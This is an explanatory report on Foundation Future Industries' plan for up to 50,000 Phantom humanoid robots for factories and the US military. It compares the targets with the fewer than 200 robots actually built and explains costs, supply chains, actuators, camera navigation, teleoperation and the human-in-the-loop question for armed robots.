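# Foundation's plan for 50,000 Phantom humanoid robots, including military use

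## Foundation, its Phantom robot and the announcement

Late in 2025 Foundation Future Industries, a robotics startup in San Francisco, said it would build up to 50,000 humanoid robots by the end of 2027. Foundation meant the robot, called Phantom, for companies with factories or warehouses and for the US military. Phantom is 5 feet 9 inches tall, weighs 180 pounds and is designed to carry up to 44 pounds (20 kilograms), "including lethal weaponry", according to Assembly Magazine's *Start-up Aims to Make Humanoid Robots for Military* (2025).

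Foundation plans to build a total of 50,000 Phantoms by the end of 2027. This is the sum of its yearly targets for 2025, 2026 and 2027, and most of the robots are due in the last year.

### How the plan became public

Koetsier asked Sankaet Pathak, Foundation's co-founder and chief executive, about the plan in *Terminator?*, an episode of the podcast TechFirst recorded at US Thanksgiving 2025. Koetsier read out the yearly targets himself, so Foundation had evidently shared them before the interview. NewsNation's *AI-powered soldiers*, a television report from the same year, also gave a target of 10,000 robots for 2026. Pathak was less confident than later headlines suggested. He gave the whole plan a "non-zero chance" and called it exceptionally hard.

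Koetsier then wrote up the story in a Forbes column. In *Humanoid Robots For War And Work*, the post announcing the column, Koetsier gives the figure as "up to 50,000 robots by the end of 2027", which makes 50,000 a maximum. Assembly Magazine published the yearly targets on 17 December 2025. A day later Alleyne (2025), in *This New Startup Plans to Deploy 50,000 Humanoid Robots by 2027*, gave the figure without "up to" and wrote that some of the robots would go to warehouses and others to the US military.

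Other reports that quoted Pathak's remarks to Forbes changed the plan further. NextGen Defense and TechCentral.ie both wrote that Foundation would build 50,000 Phantoms for the US military, and neither mentioned factories in that sentence. But Pathak had described both military and factory uses to Koetsier, and the only robots he reported at work were two in a car plant. The 50,000 was the company's own goal, and he did not describe any signed orders. He said Foundation needed about five large deals, and he named no buyer.

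Miller (2025) described a demonstration of the robot that autumn at Newsweek's offices in *Ultimate Warrior?*, which the magazine published on 28 November. In the standfirst, Newsweek concluded that there was "still a ways to go".

Pathak said soldiers could use Phantom for dull work such as surveillance and carrying weapons and ammunition to troops, and then for riskier jobs such as searching a cave or building for enemy fighters, Assembly Magazine reported. Pathak calls the riskier jobs "first body in", because the robot enters before any soldier does, when nobody yet knows what is inside. When Koetsier remarked that none of this involved pulling a trigger, Pathak said that at some point it probably would. Pathak argued that defenders have no need to show themselves if the first machine through the door is harmless, so the robot has to be dangerous to be useful.

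Pathak added that Foundation was preparing a first pilot for breaching buildings. But the company still had not armed the robot some months later, when Pathak told Euronews that he expected to start testing weapon options "as early as next year", according to Politis' *Humanoid Combat Robots Could Deploy as Soon as 2027*.

### The company and its founders

Pathak, Mike LeBlanc and Arjun Sethi started Foundation in April 2024, according to a fundraising pitch that CNBC obtained and described in a report republished by NECN. The company was then called Foundation Robotics Labs, and the BBC still called it Foundation Robotics in a 2026 report republished by Hiru News. The abstract of Campbell's 2026 TIME feature, *March of the Machines*, credits only LeBlanc and Pathak as founders, while Focal News' *Foundation Cofounder Sues SoMa Robotics Startup, Alleging Fraud and Unpaid Wages* (2026) names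 all three.

Pathak was previously chief executive of Synapse, a financial technology company that went bankrupt in 2024. LeBlanc served in the US Marine Corps for 14 years, according to The Next Web's *A startup with a bankrupt fintech CEO and a president's son*. Oitzman (2025), in *From combat to space*, adds that LeBlanc was a major and has a degree from Harvard Business School. Between the Marines and Foundation, LeBlanc co-founded Cobalt Robotics, a maker of security robots that patrol buildings on their own. Oitzman reports that LeBlanc raised $120 million there, led a team of 250 and oversaw the company's sale. Sethi runs Tribe Capital, the venture capital firm that led Foundation's first funding round of $11 million. Pathak described Sethi to Koetsier as "an ex-Pentagon person".

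Foundation's early fundraising is a reason to read its forecasts with care. In June 2024, CNBC reported that Foundation had claimed in its pitch to investors that the carmaker General Motors (GM) had committed to invest and would be its first customer, with a targeted order of $300 million. Foundation also claimed that GM had agreed to let it record data in GM factories, and that a team was in GM's Mexico plant that week to begin. A GM spokesman replied that the two companies had never had an agreement of any kind and called any claim to the contrary fabricated. LeBlanc confirmed GM's version and told CNBC that the marketing material was an embarrassment. Pathak did not respond to CNBC. This doesn't prove anything about the plan for 50,000 robots, which came a year and a half later, but it does mean that confirmation from a customer or a government deserves much more weight than the company's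 word alone.

Foundation developed Phantom quickly, which Pathak attributed mainly to acquisitions when he spoke to Koetsier. The company bought an AI research laboratory in Munich and a hardware company whose actuators, the motors and gearing that move each joint, went into the robot. It then hired people from Tesla, SpaceX, Boston Dynamics and 1X, another maker of humanoids. According to Pathak, the upper body worked by January 2025, and by late November the company had a complete robot that could walk. Reporters have seen the robot in person. The BBC's correspondent found a Phantom handling children's coloured blocks so that Foundation could collect data on how it handles objects, then watched Pathak push it around a room to show its balance.

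Selling robots to armies is one part of a much longer plan. Pathak named the company after Isaac Asimov's *Foundation* novels, whose plot spans centuries, and published a "master plan" on its website that ends with a city-like base on the Moon. Before building there, the company would have to show that thousands of robots can build infrastructure somewhere remote on Earth, and Pathak suggests Antarctica. Funding that would take billions of dollars in profit, so the company would need to build tens of thousands of Phantoms. Pathak also thinks enough robot labour would free people from jobs they take only because they must.

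The founders became interested in military work for different reasons. Pathak told Koetsier about being interested before partnering with LeBlanc and Sethi, because the US armed forces build and maintain bases in very remote places, a skill the Moon plan needs. Pathak said LeBlanc and Sethi cared more directly about giving American forces better tools. LeBlanc has made a moral case for military use, and The Next Web quotes the company's belief in "a moral imperative to put these robots into war instead of soldiers".

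### Why the plan drew notice

Foundation stood out for seeking military customers. Startups often publish production targets they are unlikely to meet, and several other companies build humanoids for factories. But leading makers of legged robots have pledged not to arm their machines, and NewsNation described Foundation as breaking with them and as the only known humanoid company deliberately building for military use. CNET's Jesse Orrall, who visited the company for a demonstration, also said its embrace of the defence industry distinguished it from its many competitors.

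Foundation openly sought contracts with the Department of Defense. Pathak criticized other makers' refusal to weaponize robots, telling Assembly Magazine that it "sounds virtuous on face value, but it really isn't".

The claim that Foundation is alone holds only for humanoids. Semafor lists it among several startups, including Scout AI, that want to build robot forces with the Pentagon, and notes that the US military is also testing four-legged robots for reconnaissance. Foundation differed by offering a humanoid for such work and saying in advance that the robot might carry a gun. The company drew more attention later, when Eric Trump, a son of the US president, became an investor and adviser.

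### The basic terms

A humanoid robot is roughly human-sized, with two arms and two legs, and can in principle use places and tools made for people. Unlike a robot vacuum cleaner, it should be able to climb stairs, open a door and pick up a broom. The commercial argument for this shape is that a factory or an army would not have to rebuild anything to use the robot.

Uncrewed ground vehicles, which are robots on wheels or tracks, already do much of the military work Foundation has in mind for Phantom. Police bomb squads use small tracked ones to approach abandoned suitcases while officers stay back. Armies use them to bring up supplies, evacuate the wounded, deal with mines or carry weapons, and Koetsier pointed to the first two uses in Ukraine. These vehicles are stable when standing still and do not have to balance, so Phantom's legs are worth having only if they take it where wheels and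 tracks cannot go.

Phantom can be teleoperated, meaning that a person controls it from a distance. The operator wears a virtual-reality headset and holds hand controllers, which Orrall tried at Foundation's premises. When a person is steering the robot in a demonstration, a successful movement is evidence about its joints and balance, but little evidence of whether its software could have chosen the same movement.

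A human in the loop is a person who must approve a particular step before a machine can take it. For an armed robot, that step is firing. Pathak told Koetsier that Phantom would follow the practice with military drones, which are "autonomous on how, but not on what", meaning that the software works out how to move and a person decides where to go and what to shoot. NewsNation reported that AI would flag targets, chart paths and calculate trajectories, and a person would make the final decision on using a weapon. Electronics360's *Humanoid robot soldier brings Star Wars-style sci-fi to the battlefield* (2025) reported the same assurance about the decision to fire.

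Pathak is not always so careful, and also predicted in the NewsNation interview that forces on air, land and sea "would be autonomous". The two statements are consistent if "autonomous" refers to movement and not to the choice of targets, as Pathak explained to Koetsier. Even so, the assurance allows for very different amounts of human judgement. An operator counts as a human in the loop whether they have watched a building for an hour or have three seconds to accept a target flagged by software.

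An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once someone has activated it, can select and attack targets without further human action. A garden sprinkler with a motion sensor works in a similar way. Its owner decides where to put it and switches it on, but doesn't choose what it sprays. Whether an armed Phantom is an autonomous weapon system depends on its controls, since the body could be identical in both cases. It has a human in the loop if an operator must approve each shot, but would be an autonomous weapon system if its software could choose a person and fire unaided.

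### Timeline

- **April 2024:** Pathak, LeBlanc and Sethi start Foundation.
- **August 2024:** American Banker's *Former Synapse CEO raises $11 million for his new robotics startup* reports the first funding round.
- **Late November 2025:** Pathak discusses the production plan with Koetsier.
- **17 December 2025:** Assembly Magazine prints the plan.
- **26 February 2026:** Abdullahi (2026), in *San Francisco Startup Pitches Armed Humanoid Robots to Trump Administration*, reports talks about arming Phantom.
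- **3 April 2026:** Semafor reports a $24 million Pentagon deal and the start of tests in Ukraine.
- **30 October 2026:** Foundation fails to pay its staff on time, according to Wilkins (2026), in *Eric Trump’s Robot Soldier Startup Fails to Pay Employees*.
- **November 2026:** Foundation launches a second model, the Phantom MKII, according to a Foundation Future Industries press release.
- **25 November 2026:** Pathak dismisses LeBlanc, as Maxwell (2026), in *SF Robotics Startup Founders Sue Each Other Over Millions*, reports.
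- **2 December 2026:** LeBlanc sues Foundation and Pathak, according to Focal News.

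## The production plan and the number of robots built

Foundation planned to build 10,000 robots in 2026, but by early December it had built fewer than 200. Maxwell reports that the lower figure comes from a source inside the company who spoke to NBC Bay Area, a local television station. The plan had changed several times by then. Some versions give the total built by a certain date, while others give a yearly rate or a factory's capacity. The numbers 40,000 and 50,000 are each used with more than one meaning.

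### How the target changed

- During 2025, the founders told NBC Bay Area that they would be producing 10,000 to 20,000 robots a year by the end of 2026, according to Maxwell.
- In late November 2025, Koetsier read out a plan for 100 robots in 2025, 10,000 in 2026 and 40,000 in 2027. Pathak replied that Foundation would finish 2025 with more than 40 and that he did not know whether it would reach 100.
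- On 17 December 2025, Assembly Magazine printed the same plan with 40 robots for 2025.
- Around June 2026, the target was 40,000 robots a year by the end of 2027, at under $20,000 each, according to Open Magazine's *Are Humanoid Robots the Future of Warfare or Just Expensive Science Fiction?*, an article that draws on BBC reporting.
- On 23 July 2026, Pathak told the news agency Reuters that a factory able to build 5,000 Phantoms a year would open in October. Foundation would start building a second one, for 50,000 a year, early in 2027, Jain reported.
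- On 23 November 2026, Antipov (2026), in *Терминаторы выходят из фантастики. В США готовят массовое производство человекоподобных роботов*, wrote that Foundation would start making the Phantom MKII in California in early 2027. It expected to build several hundred at first and to raise output to several thousand by the end of the year.

Pathak's revenue forecast confirms that the original 50,000 was a running total. He told Koetsier that 10,000 robots would bring in about $1 billion a year, or $100,000 each, and that "40,000 robots the following year" would raise the figure to about $5 billion. At that rate, $5 billion requires 50,000 robots, so Pathak was adding the 40,000 new ones to the 10,000 already at work.

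A production rate that a company hopes to reach by the end of a year is a much weaker promise than a total for that year. A factory working at a rate of 40,000 robots a year in December 2027 would build about 3,300 that month. If its output had climbed steadily from nothing in January, it would have built about 20,000 over the whole year. So the June 2026 target looks like the December 2025 one but could mean half as many robots in 2027.

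A factory with room to build 5,000 robots a year may not have the parts, workers or orders to do so. If the October factory had opened on time and run at full capacity throughout 2027, it would have built 5,000 Phantoms, a tenth of the 50,000 originally planned. Building more would have required a second factory, which Foundation had not yet started to build. By November 2026 the company was hoping to build several thousand robots. If that means 5,000 in the year, it is an eighth of what Foundation had planned a year earlier for 2027.

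The Next Web also reported a long-run goal of 30,000 robots a year. This is odd given the plan for 40,000 in 2027, since output would later have to fall by a quarter.

The mistaken reports that all 50,000 robots were for the US military probably come from the opening of Koetsier's article. Koetsier first mentioned robots for work, then wrote that Phantom would carry lethal weapons and fight, and that Pathak planned to build 50,000 "of them". None of the targets divides the total between factories and armed forces, so the number of military robots planned is unknown.

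### How many robots Foundation built

Pathak had told Koetsier that in 2026 Foundation would have to build a couple of hundred robots in the first quarter and perhaps a thousand in the second, then ramp up to about 5,000 in the third and fourth. He must have meant 5,000 in each quarter, since otherwise the year's total would be only about 6,200. Foundation built no more robots in eleven months than he had planned for the first quarter.

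Maxwell puts the output at less than 1% of the company's most ambitious target, a rate of 20,000 robots a year. It is less than 2% of the 10,000 robots in the yearly plan.

The figure of 200 comes from one unnamed person, who could have had reasons to make the company look bad. At the time, the founders were suing each other and staff were waiting for their wages. But the number fits what else is known. Foundation had roughly 80 employees and assembled its robots mostly by hand. It also planned to begin MKII production with several hundred robots, which would be oddly few for a company that had already learned to build thousands.

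Pathak expected to finish 2025 with more than 40 robots, and The Next Web uses 40 as the starting point, but neither is a final count. On that basis, Foundation had built at most about 240 robots by early December 2026. To reach 50,000 by the end of 2027, it would have to build about 136 a day throughout 2027.

To meet the plan, Foundation's yearly output would have had to rise 250-fold in 2026, from 40 robots to 10,000, and another fourfold in 2027, a 1,000-fold increase over two years. The actual rise in 2026 was less than fivefold. The Next Web wrote that going from 40 robots to 50,000 would take a 250-fold increase, but the correct figure is 1,250-fold, and it compares one year's output with a three-year total.

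The number built is also larger than the number at work. In November 2025, Foundation expected to end the year with more than 40 robots, but the two in the car plant were the only ones Pathak reported at work. He told Koetsier that the company was preparing to ship another 10 to 15. This gap isn't surprising, since a young company needs many of its early robots for development, but it makes even an accurate production figure a poor guide to how many robots customers have.

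Output in 2026 was probably low partly because the successor model, the MKII, came late. Earlier in the year The Next Web expected it within the month, but Foundation did not present it until November. The company had little reason to build thousands of the first model if a stronger, waterproof and cheaper one was about to replace it. Lack of money was probably another reason.

### What 50,000 robots would cost

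A Phantom MK1 costs about $150,000, according to The Next Web, so 50,000 would cost about $7.5 billion. If Foundation could build each robot for $20,000, the upper end of its long-term goal, 50,000 would cost $1 billion. The MKII's cost is somewhere between the two. Antipov reports that Foundation has halved the cost of its parts and materials. If the total cost per robot also fell by half, 50,000 would cost $3.75 billion.

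Foundation had raised little by comparison. It added to its first round of $11 million in early 2025, for a total of about $21 million, according to Sacra's company profile, *Foundation*. At $150,000 per robot, that would have paid for about 140 robots.

| | 50,000 robots at $150,000 each | 50,000 robots at $20,000 each |
|---|---|---|
| Total cost | $7.5 billion | $1 billion |
| Compared with $11 million raised | about 680 times | about 90 times |
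| Compared with $21 million raised | about 360 times | about 48 times |

Robotics Press' *Humanoid Robotics Sector Funding Surge* notes that the data firm CB Insights reports $11 million in funding for Foundation, while another firm, Premier Alternatives, reported $111 million and a valuation of $1.1 billion as of May 2025. It's hard to tell which is right, but even $111 million would pay for only 740 robots at $150,000 each, or 5,550 at $20,000. The $500 million that Foundation was seeking in 2026 would pay for about 3,300 at $150,000 each.

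A company can build some robots and use the money they earn to build more, so it does not need all the money at the start. Whether this would work for Foundation depends almost entirely on what a robot costs, because the company leases its factory robots for about $100,000 a year and has to pay for each one before the robot earns anything. A robot that costs $150,000 takes 18 months to earn that back, even if it never breaks down and nobody has to look after it.

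If Foundation had built and leased 10,000 robots in 2026, the leases would bring in at most $1 billion in 2027. The next 40,000 robots would cost $6 billion at $150,000 each, so the company would need about $5 billion from investors or lenders. At $20,000 each, they would cost $800 million, which the leases could cover. Lease income can therefore fund the company's growth only once robots are cheap to build. Manufacturers usually reach low costs by producing in large numbers, so Foundation would need outside money until then. Selling robots outright to the government would bring in cash sooner, but only if the government ordered thousands of them.

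Leasing out all 50,000 robots would also require very large orders. Pathak told Koetsier that each of the five large deals he hoped for could grow to hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Five deals worth $200 million a year each would cover 10,000 robots in total. To cover all 50,000, each of the five customers would have to lease 10,000 robots and pay $1 billion a year.

### What mass production would take

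Pathak argued that the ramp-up was possible. Foundation had set up its first manufacturing cell next to its design studio in San Francisco, where people did most of the assembly. He wanted to keep assembly mostly manual through 2026, because a company that automates too early builds its wrong assumptions into the machinery. He called this the lesson of Tesla, and Foundation's head of manufacturing had worked on the ramp-up of Tesla's Model X and Model Y. Pathak also said that building a person-sized robot does not require very large machines and takes fewer precision machines than building an iPhone.

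This is a sensible way to build the first few hundred robots. But a company that relies on manual assembly can build more only by hiring and training more people and finding space for them. The robot maker 1X has a 58,000-square-foot factory in Hayward, California, with more than 200 workers. It aims to build about 10,000 home robots a year there at first, according to Hoodline's *Hayward Robot Plant Gears Up To Crank Out 100,000 Home Helpers* (2026). At the same ratio, Foundation would need 232,000 square feet and about 800 workers, ten times its entire staff in late 2026, to build 40,000 robots a year. It could well need more, since 1X had not yet shown that it could build 10,000 a year, and 1X's robot weighs 66 pounds, compared with 180 for Phantom.

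Actuators are the biggest supply problem. They make up 40 to 60 percent of the cost of a humanoid's parts, according to Interesting Engineering's *The Humanoid Robot Reality Check* (2026), an industry report. Phantom's upper body has 19 degrees of freedom, or independent directions in which its joints can move. If each needs one actuator, 40,000 robots would need 760,000 actuators in a year for their upper bodies alone, or more than 2,000 a day. The Chinese firm Leaderdrive, which specializes in gears for robot joints, is investing in capacity for another million gears a year. Foundation would have to come close to matching that expansion in its first year of mass production.

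Many humanoid makers buy gears called harmonic reducers from a few suppliers, and Interesting Engineering estimates that one Japanese company has 80 to 85 percent of the world market. Foundation designs its own actuators with a different kind of gear, so it shouldn't have to wait for the same part. But it also can't simply order more from an established supplier when it wants to grow. Elon Musk described a similar problem at Tesla in July 2026, when he told analysts that "there is no existing supply chain" for the company's Optimus humanoid because everything on it is new.

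Even a company that designs its own motors needs magnets, and powerful actuators use ones made with the rare-earth metal neodymium. Interesting Engineering reports that China has about 90 percent of the world's capacity for processing these magnets. China also has about 77 percent of battery production capacity. According to Antipov, Pathak has said that Foundation already buys most of its components in the United States and allied countries, but the company could still depend on China for a few essential parts. That would be awkward for any American manufacturer, especially one that wants to supply the US military.

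Foundation would also have to test each actuator before assembly and each finished robot afterwards. A writer with experience at a robot company argued in The Robot Report that a humanoid's actuators must be precise, powerful, durable and consistent from one unit to the next. If one is slightly out of specification, the robot walks badly or falls. With 19 actuators in the upper body, a 1 percent fault rate would leave about one robot in six with at least one faulty actuator. At 40,000 robots a year, about 110 finished robots would have to pass testing every day.

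Repair work would grow with the total number of robots in use, not just the year's output. Because Foundation leases its factory robots, it is responsible for repairing them. Pathak wants them to last six to eight years. He told Koetsier that Foundation would need to spend little on sales but a lot on technicians, maintenance and safety. If one technician could look after 50 robots, which is only a guess, a fleet of 50,000 would need 1,000 technicians. Foundation designed the MKII so that workers can replace damaged joint modules on site, which would make repairs easier.

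### Output of other humanoid makers

Other companies have built thousands of humanoids, nearly all of them in China. Interesting Engineering collected the following figures up to July 2026, except those for Foundation.

| Maker | Country | Robots built or shipped |
|---|---|---|
| Unitree | China | More than 5,500 shipped in 2025; about 11,000 built in total |
| AgiBot | China | 10,000 built in total by 30 March 2026 |
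| UBTECH | China | About 1,000 of its Walker S2 model built by late December 2025 |
| Figure | US | About 150 shipped in 2025; more than 350 of its Figure 03 model built by April 2026 |
| Agility Robotics | US | About 150 shipped in 2025 |
| Tesla | US | None confirmed from its new production line by July 2026; an estimated few hundred earlier robots |
| 1X | US and Norway | No independently confirmed number of deliveries |
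| Foundation | US | About 40 built in 2025; fewer than 200 in 2026 |

These figures vary in reliability. Unitree's figures for itself come from its stock market listing prospectus, which auditors had checked. The 2025 figures for Figure and Agility come from the same prospectus, so they are a competitor's estimates. Another estimate is that only about 75 Agility robots are in service.

Building fewer than 200 robots in a year puts Foundation in the same range as Figure and Agility in 2025, two of the best-funded humanoid startups in the United States. Foundation's targets were unusually large, though Musk also predicted that thousands of Optimus robots would be working in Tesla's factories by the end of 2025.

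1X has an even larger target of 100,000 robots a year by the end of 2027, Hoodline reports. It has more to support its target than Foundation does, because it has more than 10,000 advance orders and a working factory that went from permits to operation in about three months. That speed is also the best argument that Foundation's second factory could have opened during 2027. But an advance order requires only a refundable $200 deposit, and deliveries will be a better test of the factory and the demand.

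China's lead comes largely from its suppliers. Interesting Engineering explains that a Chinese humanoid maker can find companies for gears, motors, battery cells and assembly within a few hundred kilometres, with government-backed capital available at each stage. An American maker typically has to import several of these parts from Japan, Taiwan and China itself. Unitree aims to ship up to 20,000 humanoids in 2026, according to Abdullahi. Foundation's target of 10,000 robots that year was therefore realistic for Unitree, the world's largest maker, which had shipped thousands the year before.

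Estimates of humanoid robots shipped worldwide in 2025 range from about 13,000 to 18,000. Abdullahi cites the research firm Omdia for the lower figure and for China's share of roughly 90%. The higher figure comes from Bank of America analysts, who put the 2024 total at 2,500. By their estimates, the industry grew about sevenfold in 2025, while Foundation was planning to grow 250-fold. Foundation's target for 2026 would have been more than half of worldwide shipments in 2025, and its target for 2027 more than double them.

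The market may grow quickly. The Next Web reports that Goldman Sachs forecast shipments of 50,000 to 100,000 humanoids worldwide in 2026. JPMorgan expects US production to reach 300,000 to 400,000 units by 2030 and 1.5 million by 2035 (Gunn, 2026, *US humanoid robot production could hit 400,000 units by 2030, JPMorgan says*). If forecasts like these are right, an American company could eventually build 40,000 humanoids in a year, but they don't make it more likely that Foundation would do so in 2027.

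Most humanoids sold so far have also gone to a different kind of customer from the ones Foundation wants. Universities and research institutions bought 70 to 74 percent of the robots that Unitree, the world's largest maker, sold in 2025. Only about 9 percent, or about 500 robots, went into what Unitree classes as real industrial use. Foundation planned to build about 80 times that number in 2027.

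## How the Phantom robot works, from MK1 to MKII

Reporters have watched the first Phantom, the MK1, walk, handle small objects and copy an operator's arm movements. But it can carry only about a quarter of its own weight, and it works poorly in damp or dusty conditions. Foundation designed the MKII to fix both problems. Nearly all the specifications for both robots come from the company, and they aren't always consistent.

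### The body of the MK1

The MK1 has a steel and plastic body, according to Miller. Most reports give its height as 5 feet 9 inches, but Foundation listed it as 5 feet 11 inches on its product page in April 2026.

The payload is less certain. Foundation listed 40 kg in one place on that page and 20 kg in another, without explaining the difference. Assembly Magazine and most other outlets printed 20 kg, while Antipov later wrote that the first model could manage 23 to 27 kg. The 40 kg figure might be for two arms and the 20 kg figure for one, or one of the figures might be out of date. The safest assumption is 20 kg, a little less than the usual airline limit for a suitcase.

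Foundation also lists 29 degrees of freedom for the whole robot, and *Phantom MK1*, an entry in the online humanoid catalogue Humanoid.Guide, lists 19 for the upper body. If both are right, the legs have ten, or five each. Many humanoids have six per leg, with three at the hip, one at the knee and two at the ankle. A robot with five has to compensate with the rest of its body, for instance when it stands on a sideways slope. Humanoid.Guide marks its entry "Not Verified", so it isn't independent confirmation of any of these numbers.

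The Phantom's top speed is 1.7 metres a second, or just under 4 miles an hour, a brisk human walk. The upper torso holds the sensors, computers, cameras and batteries, according to TechCentral.ie's *US army eyes rollout of robots with human-like capabilities* (2025). This keeps the legs light enough to swing quickly, but the most delicate parts fall the furthest if the robot tips over.

### Actuators and cycloidal gears

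Electric motors work best at high speed and low torque, but a knee has to turn slowly and with a lot of force. Each joint therefore needs a gear between the motor and the limb, and Foundation uses cycloidal gears.

In a cycloidal gear, a disc with a wavy edge sits inside a ring of fixed pins. The motor turns an off-centre cam in the middle of the disc, and the cam pushes the disc around the inside of the ring. The disc has one wave fewer than the ring has pins, so each full turn of the motor rotates the disc backwards by one wave. Similarly, a coin rolling around the inside of a slightly larger ring hardly turns as it completes a whole lap. Rods through oversized holes in the disc carry this slow rotation to the limb without the wobble.

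In a gear with 20 waves and 21 pins, for example, the motor turns 20 times for each turn of the joint, and the joint has 20 times the motor's torque, or turning force, minus losses to friction. Foundation's page doesn't give the Phantom's gear ratio.

Foundation lists a peak torque of about 160 newton-metres for the legs, 119 for the shoulders and 20 for the wrists. Holding the MK1's 20 kg payload 60 cm in front of the shoulder takes about 118 newton-metres, just under the peak for one shoulder. The arm's own weight adds to that load, and motors can usually sustain their peak torque only briefly before they overheat, so in practice the robot would have to use both arms or hold the payload closer.

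Cycloidal gears suit a legged robot because they handle the shock that every step sends up the leg. Many of the waves press against pins at once and share the shock, whereas ordinary gears usually meet at only one or two teeth. The harmonic reducers in many other humanoids are light and precise, but they depend on a thin metal cup that flexes as the motor turns. A hard knock can damage the cup or make its teeth skip.

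Foundation also lists a "back-driving torque" of less than 1 newton-metre. This is the twisting force needed to turn an unpowered joint from the outside. When this figure is low, the joint gives way a little if a foot lands harder than expected, as a human knee does. The software can also estimate the load on a joint from its motor current, because so little of that current goes into overcoming friction. Foundation advertises torque control without sensors, which presumably works this way and means one fewer part in every joint.

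But a joint that turns so easily can't hold its position without power. Phantom uses energy even when standing still and would probably collapse if its battery ran out.

Cycloidal gears are also hard to make. If the disc fits too loosely, the joint has play, called backlash, and if it fits too tightly, friction rises. The off-centre disc shakes, so makers often use two discs that cancel out each other's motion. Foundation claims low backlash, quiet running and little wear, but its page has no measurements to support this.

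### Cameras instead of lidar

Tomorrow's World Today reports that the MK1 navigates mainly by cameras, while many other humanoids use lidar, a sensor that times how long laser pulses take to return. According to Robozaps' shop listing, *Phantom MK1*, the robot has six cameras with an almost complete view around it, an inertial sensor for balance, encoders that measure the angle of each joint, and "3D infrared". The listing also gives the robot's height as 175 millimetres, so it was not carefully checked.

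Software can work out distance from two cameras in roughly the way people do with two eyes. It finds the same point in both pictures and measures how far the point has shifted between them:

distance = focal length × gap between the cameras ÷ shift

Suppose the cameras are 10 cm apart and have a focal length of 1,000 pixels. A door handle 2 metres away shifts by 50 pixels between the two images, and one 10 metres away shifts by 10. If the software is wrong by one pixel, it misplaces the near handle by about 4 cm and the far one by about a metre. A lidar's error would typically be a few centimetres at either distance.

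In darkness, the software has no points to match, which is a serious weakness in a robot that Foundation wants to send into caves and buildings ahead of soldiers. A lamp would solve the problem in a warehouse, but in a fight it would reveal the robot's position. Light from an infrared lamp is invisible to the naked eye, but someone with night-vision goggles could see it. If the robot does have a 3D infrared sensor, it could probably still measure short distances in the dark, because most such sensors project their own light.

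Lidar would not help as much in smoke. Smoke scatters light on its way to a camera, which reduces the picture's contrast, but it also scatters lidar's laser pulses. Thermal cameras and radar work better in smoke.

*Phantom on the Field* (Hamamoto, 2026) reports that Foundation uses few sensors because, the company argues, extra ones create conflicts. If two sensors place the same object in different positions, the software must spend time deciding which is right, and it can choose wrongly. This argument is reasonable in a well-lit factory, where cameras rarely fail. But disagreement between sensors also warns the software that something is wrong. With cameras alone, it could misjudge a step in poor light and have no warning before the robot fell.

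Cameras do have one military advantage. They emit nothing, whereas an enemy with the right detector can pick up a lidar's laser.

### From an instruction to a movement

Humanoid.Guide describes the MK1's software as going from task to motion with the help of a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots. If a worker tells a robot of this type to "move these cases", the order passes through four stages:

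1. A language model turns the order into a list of smaller tasks: find the cases, walk to the nearest one, grip it, lift it, carry it, put it down and return for the next. It also has to settle what the worker left out, such as where the cases should go.
2. Vision software finds the cases in the camera pictures and estimates how far away they are and which way they are facing.
3. A motion model turns each small task into a path for the hands and feet. To grip a case, for example, it has to place both hands on the sides and keep the robot's weight over its feet.
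4. Controllers turn the path into a torque for each joint. They compare the measured angle of the joint with the intended one, correct the difference and start again.

The stages run at very different speeds. AMD (2026), the chipmaker due to supply the MKII's processors, reports that its hardware can make more than 8,000 control decisions a second. The same hardware can simultaneously run a vision-language-action model, which turns images and an instruction into movements, in under 100 milliseconds. The controllers could correct the joints about 800 times while the AI model computes the next movement. A robot walking at 1.7 metres a second covers 17 cm in 100 milliseconds, but only about a fifth of a millimetre between two corrections. AMD's figures come from tests with other companies' software, so Phantom may be slower.

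The fast corrections keep the robot upright. If its weight is centred about a metre above the ground, an uncorrected lean roughly doubles every fifth of a second. A language model that took two seconds to work out a correction would be too slow to prevent a fall.

Each stage can also fail, and a polished demonstration with one familiar case tests for few of these failures. The language model might misidentify the cases the worker meant, and the joints would then accurately carry out the wrong plan. The vision software might place a handle 3 cm too far to the left, so the fingers miss it. If a case is heavier than expected, the arms sag until the controllers add torque, and the robot may have to take a step to keep its balance.

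### Teleoperation

A person can take over when the robot meets a task its software has not learned, gets stuck, or has to do something too delicate to leave to software. Operators also steer robots to record training examples. The headset shows the operator images from the robot's cameras and tracks the operator's hands. The software then calculates the joint angles that would put the robot's hands in matching positions. The robot still has to balance by itself, because a person would not feel it begin to tip and could not react quickly enough.

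In *Humanoid Robots Headed to War?*, Orrall describes controlling the MK1 this way. Orrall's CNET video shows the robot punching, walking, falling over and, with Orrall at the controls, dancing "the robot". Robotic Gizmos' *Phantom MK1 Humanoid Robot Teleoperated* adds that after calibration the operator could see tracking dots on their own hands and fingers.

Hamamoto gives a more detailed account of what appears to be the same demonstration. The operator double-tapped to take control and again to stop. At one point the system swapped the left and right hands, and the operator had to recalibrate it. The fall happened while Foundation was testing a newly trained way of walking. According to Hamamoto, the founder considered the tracking and delay good enough for controlled surroundings but not yet for dangerous work. Hamamoto wrote the article with the help of AI and calls Pathak "Pock", so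 the details need some caution, but Orrall also reports the fall.

A fall during a test of new walking software is normal in robotics. The swapped hands are more worrying. In a demonstration, the operator just recalibrates, but the same fault could injure someone if the robot were helping a person carry a heavy crate.

With a good connection, distance alone does little to hinder remote control. The Robot Report describes a similar headset system that let a researcher on the US East Coast control Unitree's H1 humanoid at the University of California San Diego. The system sent a separate picture to each eye, which gave the operator a better sense of depth. A signal takes about 20 milliseconds to cross the United States by optical fibre, and processing the video adds more delay. This is tolerable for tasks such as stacking boxes, but it makes faster tasks, such as catching a box, harder.

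### When the radio link fails

A soldier in the field would have to control Phantom by radio, and an enemy can jam a radio link by transmitting noise on the same frequencies. Video usually degrades first because it needs far more data than the operator's commands. The operator may still be able to move the robot's arm but not see what it is about to touch.

Robotics Press' *Phantom MK-1 Humanoid Combat Robot Unveiled* argues that this dependence on communications is a critical weakness in the MK1. The article is anonymous, but the point holds for any remotely controlled robot. It is a particular problem for Phantom because thick walls and rock block radio signals, so the caves and buildings that Foundation wants the robot to enter could cut the link even without enemy interference. The robot's video signal could also give away its position.

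When a robot on tracks loses its link, it can stop and wait. A humanoid has to keep balancing, which drains its battery, or lower itself to the ground. If its software were good enough, it could also safely walk back along its path until the signal returned, or finish its last order. Foundation doesn't say on its product page which of these Phantom would do.

To make the link harder to break, the radio can hop between frequencies, or a second robot can wait at the entrance and relay the signal. Drone operators in Ukraine control some of their aircraft through a fibre-optic cable that unwinds behind the aircraft and can't be jammed. A walking robot could trail a cable too, but the cable might snag on a door or wrap around a leg.

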